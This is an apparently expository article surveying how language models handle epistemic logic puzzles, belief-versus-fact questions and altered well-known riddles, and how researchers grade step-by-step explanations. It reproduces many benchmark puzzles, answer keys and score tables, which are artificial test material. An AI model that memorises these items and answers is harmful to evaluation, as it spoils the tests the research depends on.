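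Here k = 2 and q = 2, so the formula implies that a and c both know in round 1 that they are marked. Listing the worlds gives a different result. The announcement leaves four worlds, each written in the order a, b, c.

| World | Does a know its own state in round 1? | Does b? | Does c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | no | yes | no |
| 101 (the real one) | yes | no | no |
| 011 | no | yes | no |
| 111 | no | no | no |

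In the real world, agent a sees that b is unmarked. At least two agents are marked, so agent a knows at once that it and c are marked. Agent b sees two marked agents and cannot tell 101 from 111. Agent c sees nobody, so all four worlds remain possible for it, and it is unmarked in one of them. In round 1, agent a answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", which is only consistent with 101. Agent c therefore learns in round 2 that it is marked, one round later than the formula predicts.

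An explanation of this puzzle could contain the sentence "a and c are marked, and two marked agents are needed, so both know immediately." This would sound like the explanation of the ordinary puzzle, but c does not know immediately. Checking this requires considering four worlds, so a puzzle of this size is a good way to tell whether a model eliminated worlds or reused a template.

### Seven stories and partial views

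In the revised version of *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay and colleagues replaced the three levels with a grid of seven stories and two conditions for what the agents see. Three stories are classics (muddy children, wise men with coloured hats, islanders with blue eyes), and the researchers invented the other four, about a safety inspection, a health screening, the Olympic Games and a singing contest. In symmetric puzzles everyone sees everyone else, and in asymmetric ones a random table determines who sees whom. Each of the 14 cells has 100 puzzles, for a total of 1,400. Every story uses the same 100 sets of numbers, so a difference in results between two stories cannot come from the logic.

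Each puzzle has ten agents, and the model plays one of them. It has to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" when asked whether it is marked. The question always comes in the pivotal round, the first in which the agent has enough information to answer yes or no. Gabay and colleagues chose this round because the answer "cannot be read off the history", whereas at other points the agent's earlier replies, which are in the prompt, can reveal it.

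For the symmetric puzzles, that is wrong. The marked agents always find out first, all in the same round. If the model's agent is marked, nobody has claimed to know by the time its pivotal round arrives. If it is unmarked, the marked agents claimed to know one round earlier. So the model can use a rule even simpler than the formula and answer "No" if anyone has already claimed to know and "Yes" otherwise. This rule requires no counting and doesn't use what the agent sees.

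The rule gets all 100 symmetric puzzles right. With ten agents, there are 55 combinations of k and q in which the model's agent can be marked and 45 in which it can be unmarked. The benchmark has 55 "Yes" answers and 45 "No" answers, so it seems to include each combination once. Nothing suggests that any model used this rule, but a model could get a perfect score on the symmetric half by reasoning about possible worlds, by applying the formula, or by just checking who has spoken.

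Most of the models in the main analysis did solve nearly all the symmetric puzzles, in new stories as well as classic ones. That differs from the altered Cheryl's Birthday puzzle, where GPT-4 stumbled in 2024 after a change of names and months. On the asymmetric puzzles, every model's accuracy fell sharply. The effect of the story there varied by model:

| Model | Asymmetric puzzles |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low in all stories |
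| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | Low in all stories |
| GPT-5-nano | Better in classic stories |
| GPT-5 | Better in invented stories |

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models get strong results by recognising familiar structures and have a limited ability to deduce things from what others know.

### Does the drop show template use?

The paper prints the same asymmetric puzzle in each of its stories, and solving it gives an idea of the reasoning the models had to do. The solution below is not in the paper. At least eight of ten children are muddy. The model plays child 0, who sees that children 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are muddy and that child 9 is clean. Since at most two children can be clean, at most one of children 0, 1, 6 and 8 is clean.

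In round 1, children 4, 5, 6 and 7 say they know their own state, which the table lets each of them observe directly. The random tables prevent only child 0 from observing its own state. In round 2, children 2 and 3 also say they know. In round 3, child 0 has to answer.

Child 2 cannot see child 0, child 9 or herself. Suppose that child 0 is clean, or that child 9 is the only clean one. Child 2 would then see only muddy faces. As far as she could tell, either nobody was clean or she alone was, and everyone would have given the same answers in round 1 in both cases, so she could not have known her own state in round 2. Since she did know it, she must see a clean face, and it belongs to child 1, 6 or 8. That child is the second clean one, and there cannot be a third, so child 0 is muddy and the answer is "Yes".

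Both shortcuts give the wrong answer here. Eight children are muddy and the announcement was "at least eight", so the formula implies that every muddy child knows in round 1, but child 0 finds out in round 3. The simpler rule gives "No", because others have already claimed to know.

The argument is short once someone has picked out child 2, but finding her is laborious. The announcement leaves 56 worlds (one with no clean children, ten with one and 45 with two), and the solver must work out what each child would say in many of them. The model must also read a table of 100 digits, while the symmetric prompts describe who sees whom in a sentence. Gabay and colleagues correctly point out that the same procedure solves both kinds of puzzle, but it can still be harder to carry out on one kind, just as long multiplication is harder with twenty-digit numbers than with two-digit ones. A model that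 always eliminated worlds, but sometimes made mistakes in keeping track of them, would also do well on the symmetric half and badly on the asymmetric half.

The drop is therefore weak evidence of template use. Two extra conditions would better distinguish the explanations. One is a symmetric puzzle presented with a table that has ones everywhere except on the diagonal, which would show how much of the drop is due to reading the table. The other is an asymmetric puzzle as small as the three-agent example, where the shortcut is wrong but the elimination is easy. The benchmark, which uses ten agents throughout, includes neither condition.

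The differences between stories are better evidence, because the logic stays the same. GPT-5 did worse on asymmetric puzzles about muddy children, wise men and islanders than on those about gymnasts or tenants, and the researchers suggest that the famous stories trigger misleading associations. That fits a model that recognises the muddy children and applies the usual solution. GPT-5-nano showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers attribute to a stronger reliance on recognisable templates. Both explanations are plausible, but together they would explain a difference in either direction, and neither predicts which model will show which pattern.

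None of these tests involved grading explanations. Gabay and colleagues scored only the first non-empty line of each reply, so a model that answered "No" and then reasoned correctly to "Yes" would get no credit.

### Models that answered without thinking first

Gabay and colleagues left several models out of the main analysis because, on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, they scored no higher than the 55% a model would get by always answering "Yes". Most of these models gave the same answer almost every time. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, answered "No" in 99% of cases. Surprisingly, the excluded models also included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, which scored 46%, close to the 45% it would get by always answering "No".

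The most likely reason is a setting, called thinking, that turns the reasoning trace on or off. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.6 does not think unless the request turns the setting on. The paper gives no thinking setting, but it reports a temperature of 0 for every model except the GPT-5 ones. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, written for slightly earlier Claude models, lists temperature changes as incompatible with thinking. If the same restriction applied to Opus 4.6, the model must have run with thinking off. This evidence is circumstantial, since the researchers may have used a different configuration from the one their description suggests.

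The other models fit the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also scored near chance, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement describes thinking as off by default for that model. The high scorers included Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which users cannot turn thinking off, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. They also included the reasoning models GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, and a Qwen model with "thinking" in its name.

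Without thinking, a model that obeys the prompt has to answer "Yes" or "No" in its first word. If Opus 4.6 ran this way, its 46% would measure immediate guesses on a puzzle that most people could not answer at a glance either. The score would not show how well the model can solve the muddy children puzzle, and it would not be comparable to the score of a model that wrote thousands of words before answering. The explanations would still be of interest as justifications of guesses, about half of which were wrong.

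Anthropic's newer models think by default, and some, including Claude Fable 5.2, have no option to turn thinking off, so repeating the test on one of them with the default settings would measure something else. Neither version of *Beyond Memorization* includes Fable 5.2 or any other model current in December 2026, so its scores provide little evidence of what those models can do.

### Who knows who sees whom

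The asymmetric prompts also have a gap, because they include the full table of who sees whom but no statement that the agents know the table, let alone that it is common knowledge among them. The ordinary puzzle doesn't need such a statement, because the children stand in a semicircle and can see one another looking. In van Ditmarsch's description of the standard set-up, it is common knowledge from the start that no child knows whether it is muddy.

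The three-agent example shows why the assumption matters. Agent c, who sees nobody, hears in round 1 that a knows its own state and that b does not. If c knows that a sees only b, it can conclude that it is marked. But if c doesn't know who sees whom, it may be that a sees only c, b sees only a, and the real world is 110. In that case, a sees that c is unmarked and knows at once that a and b are marked, while b sees that a is marked and cannot tell whether b is marked too. Agent c would hear the same answers despite being unmarked. Since c cannot rule out this arrangement, it still cannot determine its own state in round 2, and "I don't know" is the correct answer.

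A model that read the prompts strictly could lose marks in this way, though most readers would fill in the missing assumption without noticing. The worked example with ten children does not depend on the assumption, because child 0 needs to know only that child 2 cannot see child 0, child 9 or herself, which is in the table. Other puzzles in the set may depend on it, and the accuracy figures do not show how many errors were replies of "I don't know".

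The symmetric forms of two invented stories, the Olympic and the medical, have the same gap. The agents in both stories receive sheets with everyone else's results, but the Olympic prompt doesn't tell the gymnasts what is on the other sheets. Strictly speaking, the deduction is therefore missing a premise. This resembles the version of the muddy children puzzle with private envelopes, where a change in how the information arrives blocks the deduction. The models solved these puzzles anyway, presumably because they supplied the usual assumption. The benchmark counts their answers as correct, which is probably what the puzzle's writers intended.

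### Belief, knowledge and fact

The facts in all these puzzles are invented, so a model's knowledge of the real world seldom interferes. KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) instead uses trivial logic and content that may be false. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and they tested 24 models on it.

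Belief, unlike knowledge, can be mistaken. Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about his belief. Zou reports that the model would not acknowledge the belief and instead explained that the idea is a myth.

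Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the main averages. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
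| Reduction when a first-person belief is false ("I believe that…") | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction when a third-person belief is false ("Mary believes that…") | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Changing "Mary believes" to "I believe" doesn't change the logic, but newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs and a great deal with the user's. Their results on Mary's beliefs suggest that they could distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether it is true. Zou attributes the failure to an incomplete mental model of the user, and notes that reasoning models had the problem too. A simpler possibility is that developers have trained chat models to correct users' errors, and the models do so even when the question is about something else.

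A follow-up by Nguyen and Salim (2026), *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, supports that reading. They asked ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 1,000 statements for X, half of them false. They then replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The correct answer was always "Yes", but on average the models got it right more often when X was true. The gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", however, accuracy was 14 points higher when X was false.

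Nguyen and Salim also had another model sort a sample of the written reasoning by its main strategy. In 43% of the sample, the model had checked whether X was true. When X was false, those replies were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with a different one.

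In the experiment with instructions, a model that replied "Yes" to everything would score 100%, so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would appear to fix the errors. Nguyen and Salim guarded against this in another experiment, where they reduced the attention from a model's answer to the words of the claim X. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on beliefs in false claims from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether those claims were true, where the right answer is "No", accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say "Yes". The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

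GPT-4's error in the puzzle about Robert was also what Nguyen and Salim call task confusion, because its explanation dealt with a different question. In KaBLE's version of this error, each sentence of the explanation can be true and well supported. For example, "Humans use all of their brain, so the claim is false" is correct but has no bearing on what the user believes. A reader who checks each sentence against the facts will find nothing wrong.

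## Tests that alter well-known logic puzzles

A model can also answer a famous puzzle that resembles the user's question instead of the question itself. Researchers test for this by altering well-known puzzles and checking whether the model's answer and explanation change as they should.

### Changing the logic or the wording

Some alterations change the logic but keep most of the wording. For example, each of the three children in the muddy children puzzle could have a mirror. All three would then know their own state and step forward at the first request, whereas in the usual solution Alice and Bob wait until the second. A model that still answers "the second" has given the answer to the original puzzle, which suggests that it is using a template. A right answer shows that the model noticed the mirrors, but not that it can eliminate worlds, because the altered puzzle no longer requires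 it.

Other alterations change the wording but keep the logic, as in the Cheryl's Birthday runs with new names and months. A drop in accuracy means either that the model was relying on something besides the logic or that the new wording is harder to follow. If accuracy holds, the model may have reasoned through the puzzle or recognised the old one in its new form. Either could explain the high scores on invented stories in *Beyond Memorization*.

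An early test of this kind changed little more than the numbers in a puzzle. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has, for example, four brothers and one sister. The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. Most leading models at the time were right in less than 20% of attempts, and their accuracy varied widely when the numbers changed. They often defended wrong answers with confident, plausible explanations. Some right answers came from several mistakes that happened to lead to the correct number. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reported that reasoning models did much better on these problems, although models trained on another model's reasoning still gave unstable results.

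### Memorizing and learning at the same time

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Alice says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." Of the four possible combinations, only Alice being a knight and Bob a knave is consistent with both statements. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Alice is the knave and Bob is the knight.

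Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, generated thousands of these puzzles, with two to eight people, and altered versions of each. Some alterations replaced all or part of a statement so that the answer changed, while others changed only names or the order of the statements. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on some of the puzzles and calculated a memorization score:

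LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after they are altered. If a model solves 90 of 100 original puzzles and 40 of the altered versions of those 90, its score is Acc × (1 − CR) = 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. A score near 0 is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0.

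Careless mistakes also raise the score. A model that has memorized nothing but has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, altered or not, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Such a model could score at most 0.25, whatever its chance of solving a puzzle. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain the results of the fine-tuned models, which scored about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on and generally scored higher on training puzzles than on new ones.

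Training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people, which memorizing answers could not do.

During training, the memorization score rose even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were altered. This can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 90% while the share falls from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.45. A model can therefore memorize more and reason better at the same time, so evidence that it has memorized some puzzles does not show that it cannot reason about others.

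When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, perhaps because the models kept the usual meaning of "knight". They also trained GPT-4o mini on logically flawed explanations, with the steps shuffled or one step taken from a different puzzle. Its accuracy on new puzzles still improved, though less than with sound explanations.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make the answers obvious. Every model did worse on these "unpuzzles" than on the originals.

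| Model | Original puzzles correct | Unpuzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

These figures overstate how often such edits cause errors, because people writing an unpuzzle were told to check that large models still got it wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right.

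A second comparison has a similar problem. For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues had a model write a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans in place of chameleons. All nine models they tested did better on the new versions, by 5 percentage points for o3 and up to 19 for GPT-4o. Malek and colleagues infer that the familiar wording caused some of the failures. But they also had the model try to solve each version it wrote, and asked for another if it failed. They had picked the unpuzzles partly because models failed them and the rewrites partly because a model solved them, so some gap would have appeared even if the wording made no difference.

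The written solutions are better evidence. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 replies. In 22 of these, o1 gave a wrong answer with an explanation nearly identical to the original solution. One altered puzzle has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, for a total of five ducks. o1 gave the original puzzle's answer, three, and explained that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

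In another six of the 38 replies, the final answer was right. One of these concerned a puzzle that, in its original form, has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, and the proof uses an invariant, a quantity that no meeting changes.

Let P and Y be the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, and let S be the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, P and Y each fall by 1, so P + 2Y falls by 3. The other kinds of meeting change P + 2Y by 0 or 3, so S never changes. At the start P + 2Y is 43, so S is 1. If all 45 chameleons were the same colour, S would be 0 whichever colour it was, so they can never all be the same colour.

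The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is now yes, since each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all 30 turn maroon. o1 didn't mention this pairing. It calculated that the invariant S starts at 0 and would be 2 if all 47 chameleons were purple, 1 if they were yellow and 0 if they were maroon. It concluded that they can all turn maroon.

The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An invariant can prove that an outcome is impossible, but o1 used it to prove that one is possible. Here it rules out purple and yellow without showing that any series of meetings leads to maroon. On an island with only three purple chameleons, S is also 0, but they can never turn maroon because they are all the same colour.

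### A 2026 test with riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models of any published test of this kind. The researchers collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers asked nine models and 100 people for an answer and a brief explanation.

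| Who answered | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the explanation relied on a trick that the alteration had removed. Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This links the errors to memory of particular riddles, not just to a general tendency to look for tricks.

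Fascendini and colleagues say that no model had thinking switched on. That is doubtful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine, because Google does not let users turn its thinking off. It scored only 47.0% on the altered riddles, so thinking does not by itself prevent the error. For the models that did answer without thinking, the scores are weak evidence of how they would do with it. The riddles also depend mostly on wordplay and hardly at all on long deductions. Models released since the test may do better.

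### Evidence that reasoning models are more robust

Results are more favourable on theory-of-mind tests, which ask what the characters in a story believe. In 2023, small changes to such stories made GPT-3 fail. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories with the same kinds of change, so that models could not have seen them in training. They graded the models' explanations as well as their answers.

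In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label "would override his memory". When asked why, it corrected itself. With thinking on, it answered correctly the first time. Across five of the seven kinds of alteration, Claude earned 100% of the points with thinking on and 70% with it off. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, which are also reasoning models, earned between 85% and 90%.

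De Haan and colleagues think that training for reasoning mainly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. If so, a model that fails an altered puzzle may be able to solve it, but not reliably. Their test had only two questions for each kind of alteration, and the prompts differed somewhat between models.

No model gave a fully correct answer on the other two kinds. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The expected answer is that Adu will look for it on the suitcase, since the flower is in plain view. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he will look on the chest.

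De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier benchmark that suggest the same habit. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 100% of the questions about false beliefs but only 36% of those about true beliefs, while GPT-4o scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. o1-preview has the higher average, but a model that treated nearly every story as a false-belief test would also score high on false beliefs and low on true ones.

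Other comparisons of reasoning models conflict, and thinking evidently helps with some alterations and hurts with others. On the 149 altered puzzles of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 60% and GPT-4o 30%, but these are different models, so the gap may not come from thinking alone. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with thinking on and off, using 80 questions based on simplified versions of ten famous puzzles. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 73% to 53%, and that of the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 68% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way.

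### Other explanations for the failures

A model might fail an altered puzzle because it overlooked the change. Jang and colleagues tested for this by having another model read the start of each reply and judge whether it reflected the conditions as written. Qwen3-32B passed this check 96% of the time with thinking on and 84% with it off. But only 38% of the passing replies with thinking on were correct, compared with 74% with it off. If the judge was reliable, misreading cannot explain most of Qwen3-32B's errors.

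Some altered puzzles are ambiguous. One of the unpuzzles describes a drawer of blue, black and red socks and asks how many a man must take out in the dark "to have one sock for each foot". The official answer is two. o1 answered four, which guarantees a matching pair, and many people would also assume that the socks must match. The story about Adu is ambiguous too. It says that he doesn't know what happened while he was away and asks where he will look, which suggests that he has not yet seen the flower. Fascendini and colleagues therefore accepted any alternative answer that logically worked, including one in which a horse called Sunday leaves on a Monday.

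A model might also guess that the user meant the famous puzzle and mistyped it. That guess is often sensible, and models that have memorized a riddle are best able to make it, so the recitation test does not rule out this explanation. Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that expecting a trick is rational when nearly all riddles have one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the riddle they were given needed one.

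Jang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which the model explicitly assumed the problem contained a typo. In one, it implausibly dismissed the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo. They then told Qwen3-32B, in three wordings, that the problem contained no errors and that the model must follow the text. On altered competition mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points. It solved 73% of the original problems. Suspected typos may explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

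A model's explanation can sometimes show whether a wrong answer comes from a logical error or from something else, such as misreading the puzzle. In one puzzle, four people with supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. The unpuzzle raises the limit to 300 kg, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total weight as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all cross at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and planned five crossings. It had not misread the limit, and the question is not ambiguous. It was also not solving the original puzzle on the assumption of a typo, because its third crossing carries 170 kg, which exceeds the original limit.

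## Grading an explanation step by step

Anyone who reads the reply closely will see the mistake about the 300 kg boat. But to compare models, researchers have to read hundreds of replies in the same way, so they need rules for what counts as a step and what makes a step acceptable. The same explanation can score very differently under different rules.

### Dividing the text

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line, according to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Jury*. This is simple, but a blank line can fall in the middle of a calculation or a list of cases, and some models seldom use blank lines. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a blank line only if it followed the end of a sentence. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, removed all line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.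 Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treated each sentence as a step and separated it into a premise and a conclusion.

The score depends on how an explanation is divided into steps. The invented explanation of the muddy children puzzle ended, "Carol sees two muddy faces, and there are two muddy children, so she knows that she is clean." If this sentence is graded as one step, the step is invalid. If it is divided into three steps, only "there are two muddy children" is faulty, and the last step follows if Carol knows the first two. There is one error either way, but it is one of the explanation's four steps under the first division and one of six under the second.

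### What makes a step good

Graders mostly ask whether a step agrees with the problem, whether it follows from what came before, and whether it helps. The names for these criteria vary. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a step valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies only one rule of inference. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls a step coherent if it follows from the preceding steps, and relevant if it fits the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution.

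A step can meet some of these criteria and fail others. "Bob can see that Carol is clean" is true and follows from the set-up of the puzzle, but it fails Zhou and colleagues' test of relevance if nothing later depends on it. Including it makes the deduction longer but no worse.

Graders also need a rule for steps that come after an error. In the altered Cheryl's Birthday puzzle, one incomplete elimination followed by two valid ones leads to 17 December instead of 16 April. Three common rules treat those eliminations differently:

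| Rule | First elimination | Second and third |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether each step follows from the text before it | Wrong | Right |
| Count everything built on an error as an error | Wrong | Wrong |
| Find the earliest error and stop | Wrong | Not judged |

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second rule because a solution in a mathematics competition must be entirely correct to earn full marks. Zheng and colleagues use the third rule. They point out that if a solution gives x = 2 where it should give x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still based on the wrong value, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it is correct.

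### Why one invalid step matters

Three of the four inferences in the invented explanation are valid, so its average score is 75%, even though it offers no support for its claim about what Carol knows. The conclusion of a deduction is only as secure as the weakest step it depends on, and an average does not show how weak that step is.

Zhou and colleagues therefore report all-steps validity, the share of explanations in which every step is valid. This measure is strict. If each step independently has probability p of being valid, an explanation with n steps is entirely valid with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, about 60% of ten-step explanations and 36% of twenty-step ones are entirely valid.

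The table shows their step scores next to final-answer accuracy on FLD, a collection of generated logic problems that need up to 19 steps. The step scores seem to come from FLD too, since they use its proof format. The models in the first three rows saw a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Right answers | Every step valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3% | 13.1% |
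| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on proofs in ordinary language | 67.5% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o's low validity score is not surprising, because its answers were not far above guessing. Always answering "true" would get about 45% of these problems right. DeepSeek-R1 gave a right answer with at least one invalid step on at least 64% of the problems, if both columns cover the same ones.

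The language model GPT-4.1-mini graded the steps. Zhou and colleagues checked its grading on 200 steps and found it over 98% accurate. Even if it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, it would fail only about 26% of flawless fifteen-step explanations, too few to account for scores as low as 7.6% or 13.1%.

The fine-tuned Llama model was trained on the same kind of problem, so its lead shows what training on proofs can do, not that it reasons better in general. GPT-4o made more invalid inferences but included fewer unused steps. It later used every step in 56.2% of its explanations, compared with 8.5% for the Llama model.

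Human graders have found the same pattern in harder material. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians mark every step of solutions to olympiad problems, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

### The steps in altered puzzles

*PHANTOM RECALL*, the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, applies step grading to altered versions of famous puzzles. It has 25 original puzzles and 149 variants, and covers 11 models. Five of these are small open models (from the Llama, InternLM, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families), which solved between 22% and 50% of the variants. For the step analysis, the researchers took ten explanations from each open model and sorted the steps as follows:

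| Category | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right | 46–51% |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong | 25–35% together with the next row |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong | See above |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | Restates something | None | 17–19% |

Excluding the restatements, roughly six in ten steps were sound. At that rate, if errors were independent, an explanation with five real inferences would be entirely sound about 8% of the time.

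The researchers also labelled the causes of errors. Among problems with premises, the most common was "insufficient evidence" (24–27%), where the premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion. The slip from "at least two" to "two" is an example, though strictly the fault there is in the inference, not the premise. Assumptions that the puzzle doesn't support (21–23%) and misstatements of its facts (18–22%) were the next most common. Among faulty conclusions, 33–38% came from failing to eliminate candidates properly, which was also GPT-4's first error in the altered Cheryl's Birthday puzzle.

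One variant shows how hard these labels can be to apply. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all walk the same way round, so they can never collide head-on. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered that the probability of a collision is 3/4. They assumed that each ant could walk in either direction, which makes eight patterns, and noted that only two avoid a collision. The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a premise that contradicts the puzzle.

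Under the instructions for human graders, "there are eight patterns" is a compounded failure, because a wrong premise leads to a wrong conclusion. The automatic grader, based on GPT-4o, was told instead to assume that the premise was true and judge whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion is "right" by that test, so the step counts as fortuitous correctness. That label can therefore mean either a true conclusion reached by luck or a valid inference from a false premise.

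Three people who graded the steps agreed with one another 89–93% of the time, while the automatic grader agreed with people 71% of the time. The mismatch in instructions may explain some of that gap, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report only an average, so we can't tell how much.

When a prompt told the models not to use outside knowledge, make assumptions or skip steps, the open models solved 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variants. They could evidently have avoided some of the faulty premises, but most of the wrong answers remained.

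### What follows from a false statement

In *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) looked at whether stronger models make different mistakes from weaker ones. They introduced TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to six characters. Two trained students labelled errors in 360 replies from two Llama 3 models, which are now well behind newer models.

The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model made many kinds of mistakes. It often misunderstood the rule, such as by treating knights as liars. The 70-billion-parameter model, after seeing four worked examples, mostly understood the rule but failed to work out what follows if a statement is false.

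Suppose a knave says, "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave." The statement is a lie, so at least one half is false, but not necessarily both. Three possibilities remain: both are knights, both are knaves, or Greeny is a knave and Bluey is a knight. A model that jumps to the last of these has ruled out the other two without justification. A model can make the same mistake in the muddy children puzzle by treating "Alice and Bob do not both know" as if it meant the stronger "neither Alice nor Bob knows".

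The larger model was stronger only by comparison. Even with the worked examples, it solved only 33–46% of the three-character puzzles and 10–16% of the six-character ones. The study shows which error remained once a model had grasped the rule, but gives little evidence of how often current models make it.

### Scoring the answer and the reasoning separately

Scoring answers and explanations separately gives the clearest measurements of the gap between them. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, did this for five models in late 2024. They gave the models 300 arithmetic problems and 300 short deduction problems, each in several formats. People checked the reasoning and counted it as correct only if every step was correct.

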